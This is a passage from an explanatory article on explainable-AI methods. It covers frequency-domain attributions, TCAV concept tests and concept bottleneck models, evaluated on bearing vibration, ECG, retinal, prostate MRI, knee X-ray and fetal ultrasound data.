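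An ordinary spectrum may not show a clear peak at 108 Hz, even when impacts occur 108 times a second. Each impact makes the machine ring, often at several thousand hertz, and the ordinary spectrum mainly shows the frequency of that ringing. The engineer needs to know how often the impacts occur. Engineers therefore look at the spectrum of the signal's envelope, which is the rise and fall in the strength of the ringing.

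Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, express attributions in terms of this envelope spectrum. They split the signal into its envelope and phase, and hold the phase at its recorded value. The signal is then a linear function of the envelope's frequencies, so the derivation above applies.

When the phase is held fixed, the total relevance stays the same, so all of it is assigned to the envelope's frequencies, including any that comes from the pitch of the ringing. A model that recognises a faulty machine by its pitch would still be explained in terms of impact rates. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using a map with the ringing frequency on one axis and the impact rate on the other. In the benchmark data, an inner-ring fault and a ball fault both ring at around 3.3 to 3.5 kHz. An attribution based on the ordinary spectrum gave this region both positive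 and negative relevance for the same fault, while the two-axis map separated the two faults by their impact rates.

A frequency can also be relevant in these maps because it is missing from the recording. The absence of components typical of faults counted towards a "healthy" classification. An engineer who assumes that every highlighted frequency is present will misread such a map.

### Do models that reason like engineers work better?

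Decker and colleagues used their method to compare three neural networks. They trained each one on vibrations from healthy bearings and from bearings with artificial outer-ring damage, at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks on real damage, and on recordings at 900 revolutions per minute. They measured how closely each network's reasoning matched an engineer's by calculating the share of relevance at the outer-ring frequency and ten of its multiples, allowing a deviation of 2%.

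On faults with clear symptoms in the envelope spectrum, a convolutional network had the highest share, followed by a recurrent network and then a fully connected one. They ranked in the same order on real damage, detecting 95.6%, 81.4% and 63.9% of faults. An engineer and a developer could have used the shares to predict which network would detect real damage best.

The prediction would have been only relative. At 900 revolutions per minute, even the convolutional network detected only 58.1% of faults, though almost all its alarms were correct. With only three networks, the matching order could also be a coincidence. Instead of engineers, the study used a rule that raised an alarm when enough of the envelope's energy was at the expected frequencies. The same rule determined which faults counted as detectable.

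For faults that this rule missed, the networks placed much less relevance on the expected frequencies. They may have found real signs of damage that engineers overlook, or they may have learned shortcuts. The attribution cannot show which, just as the Shapley values in the Zurich study could not show whether creatinine was a new biomarker or a coincidence.

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) extends the approach from single predictions to a model's general behaviour. It groups recurring patterns inside a network and uses an inspection layer to show which frequencies each pattern responds to. On two real bearing datasets, it found frequency bands that included the characteristic fault frequencies. Holzapfel and colleagues offer these bands as evidence for engineers to assess, but they themselves compared the bands with the fault frequencies.

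### Adding time back

A spectrum of a whole recording doesn't show when each frequency occurred. Developers can cut the recording into short windows and calculate a spectrum for each, but shorter windows measure frequency less precisely. A 0.1-second window gives frequencies 10 Hz apart, while a 0.02-second window gives frequencies 50 Hz apart, which is too coarse to separate 108 Hz from 162 Hz reliably.

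Vielhaben and colleagues measured this loss with artificial signals whose important frequencies they knew. Their localisation score compares relevance at the correct frequencies with all positive relevance. The score was 0.94 with a single spectrum of the whole signal, and fell to 0.80 with windows half as long as the signal, 0.67 with quarter-length windows and 0.36 with windows a tenth as long. A team that wants to know both when a fault appeared and which part caused it may therefore need two views of the same recording.

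### Shortcuts in speech and heartbeats

Vielhaben and colleagues also planted a shortcut to test whether the attributions would reveal it. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of "zero". The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. The only clue in the attribution over time was some relevance in the silence before and after the word, whereas the attribution over frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

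Frequencies also let developers compare models that take different inputs. Two networks classified speakers by sex, one from the raw sound wave and the other from its spectrum. The second was more accurate (98% against 92%), but for female speakers it also relied on frequencies of 18 to 20 Hz, which are far below the human voice and which Vielhaben and colleagues attribute to noise. A team that compared only accuracy would have preferred the second network without knowing about this problem.

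A network that sorted heartbeats into five types was 95.3% accurate. When its predictions were attributed to points in time, it seemed to focus on the sharp spike that cardiologists also examine. But when they were attributed to frequencies, the most relevant frequency in 44.3% of test recordings was zero, which represents the signal's average level. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. A cardiologist might first ask how the developers prepared the data. They had padded each beat to the same length, so the average may partly reflect the beat's duration, which can be medically meaningful.

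*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) applies the approach to other medical signals. The method adds up gradients along a path from a blank signal to the real one, and it works with any smooth, reversible change of variables. One of the paper's models estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. On a recording where the model was wrong by 0.93 beats per minute, the relevance was at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. The relevance was at frequencies unrelated to the heart, which can come from arm movements, on a recording where the error was 26.78 beats per minute. This gives a clinician a reason to distrust the second estimate.

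Kechris and colleagues tested whether these attributions were faithful. Deleting the most relevant 3% of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with about 9 for random frequencies. Deleting the most relevant 3% of time points changed it by 10 beats per minute. For a seizure detector, they separated brain recordings into independent sources, such as epileptic activity and muscle movement. Keeping only the most relevant source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, while keeping a random one changed it by 0.44. These results suggest that the models used the highlighted components. Kechris and colleagues did not test the maps with clinicians, so it is unclear whether clinicians would interpret them correctly.

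### Grouping many inputs into one

Experts sometimes already divide a signal into named parts. Crimping joins a wire to a connector by squeezing metal flanks around its strands, and engineers divide the resulting force curve into four phases: centring, rolling in, compression and springback. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise missing strands and trapped insulation from 500 points on this curve. It classified 95.9% of 324 test curves correctly. In one example, the nine most important points had Shapley values of 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 totalled 0.66. A list of individual points was useless to a factory operator, so Hofmann and colleagues averaged the values within each phase and coloured the phases of the curve by their averages.

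Whether Shapley values are averaged or summed can change which phase appears more important. For curves with two missing strands, the rolling-in phase had the higher average per point (about 0.0037, against 0.0029 for compression), but compression had the higher sum (about 0.57, against 0.27) because it covers 195 points and rolling in covers only 75. The sum measures a phase's total contribution, and the average measures how concentrated that contribution was. An operator who sees only the colours cannot tell whether they represent averages or sums.

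Grouping can also hide effects that cancel out. If the first half of a phase raises the score by 0.3 and the second half lowers it by 0.3, the phase appears irrelevant. A single score for each phase also doesn't show whether a phase matters only in combination with another. When Hofmann and colleagues retrained the model without useful data from springback, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.4%, a difference of about two curves. Without useful data from compression, it fell to 86.1%. Without either, it fell to between 79.0% and 80.6%, so springback mattered much more once compression was gone.

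This is the only test described here in which practising engineers judged which parts of the signal mattered. Two process experts independently rated the importance of the four phases for each type of fault from 0 to 3. For missing strands, both gave compression a 3, and the model's explanation of an example curve also put compression first. For trapped insulation, the experts gave rolling in a 3 and a 2, and compression a 3 and a 1. The model's explanation highlighted compression and, to a lesser extent, springback, which both experts had rated 0. Hofmann and colleagues call this overall agreement and suggest that the thickness of the insulation may explain the differences. That reading is generous, and a test with two experts and one example for each fault cannot establish much. The test also did not measure whether the coloured curves helped anyone find the cause of a fault.

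### Where a change of units falls short

Converting an attribution to new units doesn't make it more accurate. The derivation guarantees that the total relevance stays the same, even if the original scores had little to do with how the model works. *Feature salience* found that attributions highlighted watermarks whether or not the networks had learned to use them. Converting such scores to frequencies would only have made the mistake harder to see.

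Even the choice of software can change an explanation. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, ran the same attribution method with the same settings in two software packages. The model detected right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal that produces an M-shaped pattern on an electrocardiogram. In the example they show, only one package highlighted the M. Across 443 recordings, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, so the packages gave largely unrelated rankings of which moments mattered. Four other methods gave identical results in different packages once the settings matched.

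Developers also have few ready-made tools for this work. Peter and colleagues reviewed six software packages containing 51 explanation methods, and only one method could express its results as frequencies. None of the 52 measures for evaluating explanations was designed for frequencies. Developers can delete frequencies and see how the score changes, but Vielhaben and colleagues warn that this can create unnatural signals, to which a model may react unpredictably.

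The team also has to choose the right variables. Kechris and colleagues caution that a poor choice can produce a map that looks clean but is misleading. Experts also sometimes look for a relationship between signals. For example, cardiologists recognise right bundle branch block from patterns in several channels of an electrocardiogram, but a heatmap scores each channel separately, so it cannot show that the model relied on the combination.

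No fixed formula converts the input into certain other properties and back again. These include dried-out grease, which may affect many frequencies in a bearing's vibration, and an "atypical pigment network" in a photograph of skin. For such properties, developers can collect or simulate examples and test whether the model responds to what the examples have in common. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) does this for bearings, using simulated high-frequency resonances as the examples.

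## Testing a trained model for an expert's concept

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, uses examples chosen by an expert to find out whether a trained model responds to a concept such as "atypical pigment network". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It requires no retraining, and experts can test any concept they can illustrate, including one the developers never considered. It can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to name; finding those requires methods that start from the model's own features.

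### From examples to a score

The expert collects images that show the concept, and the developer adds random images for contrast. The images can come from outside the training data, and Kim and colleagues found that 30 per concept were sometimes enough. The developer runs both sets through the model and records each image's activations, the numbers that one of the model's layers computes from it. A linear classifier then learns a straight boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the expert's examples.

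The developer then takes cases from one class, such as melanomas. For each case, the developer calculates how quickly the model's output for that class would change if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. This rate is the directional derivative:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

Here f(x) is the list of activations for case x, h is the rest of the model, which turns those activations into the output, and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of cases where S(x) is positive.

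Suppose a layer has only two activations. Images with an atypical network cluster evenly around (4, 5), and random images cluster in the same way around (1, 1). The best boundary is at right angles to the line between the two centres, so the concept's direction is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling. For five melanomas, the derivatives might be:

| Melanoma | Gradient of the output | Derivative along the concept (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along a random direction (0.8, −0.6) |
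|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Four of the five derivatives along the concept direction are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The direction in the last column also scores 0.8, but it is meaningless because it comes from two sets of random images. A classifier will find some boundary even between such sets, and another random pair could just as easily produce the opposite direction, which scores 0.2.

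Kim and colleagues train the concept's classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly in a t-test from 0.5, the average expected from meaningless directions. A developer can also replace the expert's images with random ones and compare the two sets of scores. In one network, "dotted" failed the t-test despite scoring high for zebras in one layer, while "striped" passed.

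A score near 0 means that the concept consistently lowers the output. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A concept that slightly raises the output for every melanoma scores 1, while one that strongly raises it for 60% of them scores only 0.6. The t-test doesn't solve this, because 500 runs can make a trivial difference significant. For example, an average score of 0.52 passes easily if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. A team should look at the size of the derivatives as well as their signs.

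Experts can help check whether a direction captures the concept they meant. Kim and colleagues ranked images by how closely the model's activations for them aligned with a concept's direction. When they ranked pictures of stripes using the direction for "CEO", pinstripes came first. If a dermatologist ranks lesion images by "atypical pigment network" and sees a ruler in every top image, the examples used to define the direction need replacing.

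### A check with captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, printed captions on some of them, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions varied in reliability. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should do badly.

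For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the photograph, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the photograph as the captions became less reliable, and the photograph's TCAV score rose too. Kim and colleagues also showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 online workers. The workers correctly judged whether the photograph or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

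This is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network relies on when the alternatives are as distinct as a photograph and a printed word. Medical concepts are often much harder to separate, because two signs of disease may occupy the same patch of skin or retina.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable complication of diabetes that threatens sight. The model graded photographs of the retina from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). Doctors assign these levels by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels.

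At level 4, the results matched the grading rules, with high TCAV scores for signs that doctors associate with this level and a low score for a sign that isn't diagnostic of it. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did HMA, a sign that the paper describes as aneurysms and that is more common at level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed these results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

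She could not do so with TCAV, but she could ask the developers to retrain the model or to measure its errors separately on mild cases with and without HMA. Models trained on concepts, the subject of the next section, allow more direct corrections.

The high HMA score doesn't fully explain the error either. It means that moving a mild case's activations towards HMA usually raises the output for level 1, which by itself would favour the correct grade. To explain why the model chose level 2, a developer would have to show that the output for level 2 rises even more.

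Agreement with the grading rules can also be misleading. The signs that doctors look for include scars from laser treatment. Like the pen marks on skin described earlier, these scars were left by another doctor. A model that relied on them would follow the rules but be of little use for finding untreated disease.

### Two studies of prostate MRI

One doctor's response is weak evidence on whether concept-based explanations help clinicians more than heatmaps do. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions appeared in 37 of them, concept-based explanations in six and TCAV in three. For prostate MRI, they contrast ten radiologists' poor ratings of attribution maps with a seven-reader study, which reported that interactive concept-based explanations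 improved understanding, trust and scoring. They conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The original papers support this conclusion less strongly than the review suggests.

*Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with ten radiologists. Each looked at 20 images with an explanation and five without, and decided whether each image showed a lesion. They complained about explanation maps that were noisy or that highlighted inflammation instead of the lesion. Their average ratings for usefulness were mixed, ranging from 2.0 out of 5 for Shapley values to 3.8 for a method that also accounts for uncertainty.

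Shapley values had the lowest rating but improved detection, while another heatmap method worsened it. Methods that showed uncertainty raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 20%. The same six researchers had already reported a gain of up to 20% in *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection* (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022), so the later figure is not independent confirmation.

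The other study, *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023), describes a model trained on scans that two radiologists had annotated. The model finds lesions, classifies them and justifies each classification with features from PI-RADS, the standard reporting system for prostate MRI. Experts confirmed 1,080 of 1,352 explanations, or 80%. The benefits were for non-experts assessing PI-RADS 3 lesions, the ambiguous middle category. With the system's help, their confidence was 4.1 out of 5 instead of 3.4, and they finished 58 seconds sooner. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that their accuracy also rose by 18% and their sensitivity by 38%.

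These results can't show that concepts work better than heatmaps. Gulum and colleagues hid the model's predictions, so their radiologists had only the maps to help them. Hamm and colleagues compared readings with and without the whole system, so the gains could have come from its classifications alone. Their readers may also have seen a heatmap as well as concepts, because, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, an earlier version of the system laid a colour map over the scan.

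The readers and tasks differed as well. The radiologists in the heatmap study averaged 12 years of experience and looked for lesions on a single type of MRI image, whereas the gains in the concept study came from non-experts judging ambiguous lesions. Ud Din and colleagues also list the concept study under TCAV, although Hamm and colleagues trained their model to produce PI-RADS features instead of testing an existing model for them. A fair comparison would give the same radiologists the same scans and predictions and change only the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which five gastroenterologists compared both types of explanation and found concepts more clinically relevant than heatmaps, but a preference among so few doctors doesn't show that concepts improve diagnosis.

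### Different examples, different directions

A TCAV score depends on the images that represent the concept as well as on the model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) by explaining one scene-recognition model with examples from two public photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they calculated one direction from each collection and compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was about 0.08, or an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Yet both sets of directions separated images with the concept from images without it well. The two directions for "rock" had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.83, and a similarity of −0.02.

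Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the collections differ in what their images show. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. A simpler method, which finds correlations between concepts and the model's outputs, was just as sensitive to the choice of collection. It ranked "dog" among the top concepts for recognising a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

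Repeating the test 500 times doesn't show whether the result depends on the expert's choice of examples, because each run uses new random images but the same examples. A dermatologist who collects every example from one clinic could get a highly significant score that they wouldn't get with another clinic's photographs.

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They calculated directions for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, using batches of 500 images from two collections. Directions from different collections had an average similarity of 0.10, and even those from the same collection reached only 0.22 to 0.27. When they averaged several directions within each collection, the similarity between collections rose to 0.41.

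They interpret these figures as evidence of stability, while Ramaswamy and colleagues see a similarity of 0.08 as evidence that explanations don't carry over. The disagreement is about what to compare the figures with. Random directions in the X-ray study had similarities within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.10 is probably not chance. But a similarity of 0.10 means the two directions are about 84 degrees apart, so they can easily give different TCAV scores for the same model. A team can calculate the direction from several sets of examples, average the results, and check whether the score holds for each set separately.

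Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data. They acknowledge that this is difficult because few image collections have labels for concepts. An expert who knows how the training images were taken can help find or make suitable examples.

### Concepts that occur together

When concepts nearly always appear together, their directions are hard to tell apart. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows this with photographs of faces, where the directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are very similar.

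A model can appear to use a concept that it ignores if the expert's examples of that concept also contain something the model does use. Suppose one activation responds to pigment networks and another to rulers, and the melanoma output depends only on rulers, so its gradient is always (0, 1). The correct direction for pigment networks is (1, 0), which gives a derivative of 0. But if most of the expert's examples also contain a ruler, the classifier's direction may be (0.8, 0.6). The derivative is then 0.6 for every melanoma image, and the pigment network gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

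The simplest fix is to choose better examples, such as pigment networks without rulers, and to include rulers among the contrasting images. Kim and colleagues also suggest contrasting a concept with related concepts instead of random images, for example comparing stripes against dots and meshes. They describe using such relative directions for the signs of retinopathy, which makes it less likely that HMA scored high at level 1 only because it resembles microaneurysms.

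*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* offers a mathematical repair. While the classifiers learn, a penalty pushes the directions towards right angles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of C is one concept's direction, I is the identity matrix, and the formula adds up the squares of all the entries in the difference. For two directions of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8, the penalty is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. If they are at right angles, it is 0. The developer decides how much weight to give the penalty. With no weight, the overlap remains, but too much weight produces directions that are at right angles and no longer represent the concepts. The method also needs a layer with far more activations than there are concepts.

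The penalty changes only the directions used for the test, not the model. If a model has learned a single pattern for "suspicious lesion with a ruler beside it", two separate directions could wrongly suggest that it distinguishes the lesion from the ruler. Photographs that show one property without the other would still be the better test.

### Present in the model but unused

If a classifier can detect a concept from a model's activations, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. The network in the X-ray study, for example, is an autoencoder, which learns only to compress and reconstruct images. It makes no diagnosis, yet Maksudov and colleagues found a direction in its activations for an enlarged heart. A developer who reports that a model "knows" a concept because a classifier can detect it has skipped TCAV's derivative, which tests whether the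 concept affects the output.

An explanation may also use a concept that the model probably can't detect well. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined a method that explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to detect from a network's activations than the bathroom itself, so it seems unlikely that a model identifies a bathroom by first recognising a screen door. On their measure of how well a classifier could learn each label, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

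They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. In medicine, this rule could wrongly exclude a concept because its labels are inconsistent, even if the model responds to something real. The five dermatologists mentioned earlier, for example, agreed only moderately on atypical pigment networks, so a classifier may struggle to learn that concept.

Even a reliable positive derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change in activations, which may not correspond to any possible photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating images with and without a concept and comparing the model's outputs. Maksudov and colleagues worked on the first step, generating the images. They added the direction for an enlarged heart to a compressed X-ray, and the reconstructed image showed a larger heart. Subtracting the direction made the heart smaller.

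They measured how much the changed area overlapped the area annotators had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For enlarged hearts, their best result was 0.36, compared with 0.29 for an existing method. For atelectasis it was 0.04, compared with 0.10, and for small nodules there was almost no overlap. The pictures also show only what the autoencoder associates with the concept. To learn whether a diagnostic model uses the concept, a developer would have to run the altered X-rays through that model and see whether the diagnosis changes.

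### How many concepts people can follow

Some published explanations use hundreds of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to test how many concepts people can handle. Participants marked which concepts on a list were present in a photograph. They then used an explanation, which gave each concept a positive or negative weight, to guess which of four scenes the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

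| Explanation | Concepts present that participants recognised | Median time per image | Model's output guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32, a limit based on what people preferred rather than how many concepts they could handle. Participants were already worse at recognizing concepts when there were 16, but their ability to predict the model's output hardly changed. Concepts also helped them little more than example images did, even though the test used only photographs for which a correctly completed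 explanation would have given the right answer.

The participants were members of the public looking at everyday scenes. A dermatologist who uses the terms on a melanoma checklist every day might recognise more of the concepts, and faster. Researchers would have to test dermatologists to find out whether they do, and whether recognising the concepts helps them predict the model's mistakes.

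## Building a model that decides through the expert's concepts

The doctor who reviewed the retinopathy model wanted it to give one sign less weight at level 1, but the model had no such weight to change. A concept bottleneck model can have such a weight for every sign, because it first predicts a value for each named concept and then computes its output from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and revived an older idea. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate.

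### A correction between two steps

The model has two parts. An encoder, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into a list of concept values c. A predictor, f, turns the concept values into the output y:

$$c=g(x),\qquad y=f(c)=f(g(x))$$

Because f never receives the X-ray, everything that affects the output must pass through the concept values, which form the bottleneck. The encoder is usually a large network that nobody can read. The predictor is most often a weighted sum, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models.

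Take an invented model that predicts severe arthritis of the knee from two concepts. One is bone spurs, which are bony growths at the edge of the joint, and the other is narrowing of the space between the bones. The weights are 2.0 for spurs and 3.0 for narrowing, and a constant of −2.5 (the bias) completes the sum. For one X-ray, g outputs 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing:

$$2.0\times0.9+3.0\times0.2-2.5=-0.1$$

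The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts this score s into a probability of about 0.48. A clinician sees on the X-ray that the joint space is clearly narrow and sets narrowing to 1. The score rises to 2.3 and the probability to about 0.91. This is an intervention, in which a person overrides a predicted concept and the model recomputes its output without retraining.

The correction also shows that the error was in perception (g), because f gave a sensible answer once it had the right values. The developers might then look for more training X-rays with narrow joints. On another X-ray, the clinician may agree with both concept values, 1 for spurs and 0 for narrowing, but object to the resulting probability of 0.38 because the spurs alone look severe. This disagreement is about the decision rule (f), so the clinician and developers can discuss the weight for spurs directly. Raising it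 from 2.0 to 3.0 would give this patient a probability of 0.62, and the developers can check how the change affects everyone else's results.

This diagnosis can miss a fault in g, which can output the right value for the wrong reason. Knab and colleagues give the example of an encoder that predicts "outdoors" from grass. Someone who checks only the concept values won't notice the fault until a photograph shows an indoor lawn or a car park.

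Like the what-if tool in the Zurich study, an intervention changes the model's description of a patient, not the patient. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a concept such as swelling can improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

A zero entered by an expert can also be ambiguous. Knab and colleagues point out that in many of these models it may mean weak evidence for a concept, evidence that the concept is absent, or no information at all. A clinician who can't see part of the joint has no separate way to record that it wasn't visible.

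### Three ways to train the model

Developers need training cases with labels for both the concepts and the final output. They can then train the two parts in three ways.

- **Independent training** teaches g to predict the experts' concept labels from the images, and separately teaches f to predict the output from the experts' labels.
- **Sequential training** teaches g first and then trains f on the values that g predicts.
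- **Joint training** adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined error:

$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here L_Y penalises a wrong output for case i, L_C penalises a wrong value for concept j, and λ sets the weight given to concept errors. When λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

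The choice of training method affects how well interventions work. If g is unreliable on narrowing, f may learn to give it little weight under sequential training. This limits the damage from g's errors, but f will still give narrowing little weight when a clinician corrects the value. With independent training, f learns the proper weight from the experts' labels but relies too heavily on g's poor estimates when nobody corrects them. With joint training, g's concept values can shift away from the experts' meaning whenever that improves the output. This can cause leakage, in which concept predictions carry information about the label that the named concepts don't cover.

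### The knee X-ray experiments

Koh and colleagues tested all three kinds of training on 36,369 cases from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects X-rays and clinical data from people at risk of the disease. The models predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also graded ten concepts, including narrowing, spurs and calcification. In a second task, the models identified 200 bird species through 112 attributes such as wing colour.

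| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

For knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. But knees are a favourable case, since radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. For birds, every bottleneck model did worse than the standard network.

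Koh and colleagues also tried to read the ten knee concepts from the standard network with linear classifiers, much as TCAV does. The typical concept error with this method was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the independent and sequential bottleneck models. If a team already knows which terms its experts use, training a model on those terms is more reliable than relying on a finished network to have learned them.

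To simulate interventions, a program replaced predicted concepts with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although without corrections it had been slightly worse than the others. A joint model with λ set to only 0.01 became slightly less accurate after correction, because its concept values no longer matched what the radiologists meant.

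The knee models used a small neural network for f. Koh and colleagues also tried a weighted sum, which gives a more readable decision rule because a clinician could discuss its weights. Accuracy without corrections was similar, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

No radiologist took part in these simulations. Studies of agreement between experts suggest that a real radiologist would sometimes disagree with the recorded value. The radiologist would also have to notice which concept was wrong. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) have since tested interventions with hundreds of people. Their experiments belong with the evidence on expert judgement.

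Koh and colleagues also used the bird data to test whether the models relied on the background as a shortcut. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species and so appeared against many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues caution that this partial protection depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

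Researchers still pursue this approach for knee X-rays. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that measures each clinical feature explicitly, because models that go straight from X-ray to grade do not isolate the findings behind the grade.

### Feedback on fetal ultrasound scans

Clinicians have rarely evaluated bottleneck models. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of medical-imaging explanations, and only two used a bottleneck model. One was *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, in which Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed and tested a system for fetal ultrasound in Denmark. Ud Din and colleagues rated this study among the eight with a low risk of bias.

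In a growth scan, clinicians measure the fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone. Each measurement requires a particular view, or standard plane, and a poor view can lead to a wrong estimate of the baby's weight. The system judges whether an image shows the view well enough and explains any problems with it. Its concepts come from international guidelines and include the symmetry of the image, its magnification, the visibility of anatomical landmarks, and whether the operator could place the measuring marks correctly. An operator can act on most of these, for example by zooming in.

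The model works in three stages. The first outlines the anatomical structures. The second uses the image and these outlines to predict the concept values. It also uses the outlines alone to calculate the angle of a structure and how much of the image it fills. The third uses only the concept values and these two measurements to sort the image into one of seven categories: a standard or non-standard view of each of the three body parts, or something else. A clinician can therefore check first whether the model found the right structure, and then whether it assessed that structure properly.

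Bashir and colleagues developed the model with 9,352 images and report an accuracy of 96.3%. That figure overstates the model's performance, because 6,010 of the images showed other anatomy, which the model recognised with a precision and recall of 1. When the model classified a test image as a standard view of the head, it was right only 57% of the time.

They then evaluated it on 100 new scan videos from two hospitals. The software picked the best frame for each body part, and 36 expert clinicians compared its choices with the operators' choices without knowing which was which. On average, the clinicians preferred the software's frame 22.8% of the time and the operator's 24.5%, and otherwise rated them equal. For the thigh bone, the operators' frames met the guidelines more often. Two experts also checked the explanations for 120 images and agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and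 with the concept-based explanations in 74.2%.

For the test of usefulness, 46 clinicians from six hospitals looked at 12 images with the model's outlines and explanations:

| Group | Outlines rated useful | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| 14 experts | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| 18 obstetricians | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| 14 trainees | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All 46 | 72.4% | 75.0% |

Bashir and colleagues write that obstetricians were the most likely to find both useful, but by their own counts, experts were slightly more likely to find the explanations useful. Trainees, who presumably have the most to learn from such feedback, rated the explanations lowest. Clinicians also found the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when operators need it most.

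These results are opinions about still images, and participation in the usefulness test was voluntary. Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether the feedback improved scans or patient outcomes. The clinicians also could not change a concept value, so the largest clinical evaluation described here did not test this ability, which is what most distinguishes a bottleneck model from other explained models.

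### Replacing the expert's labels

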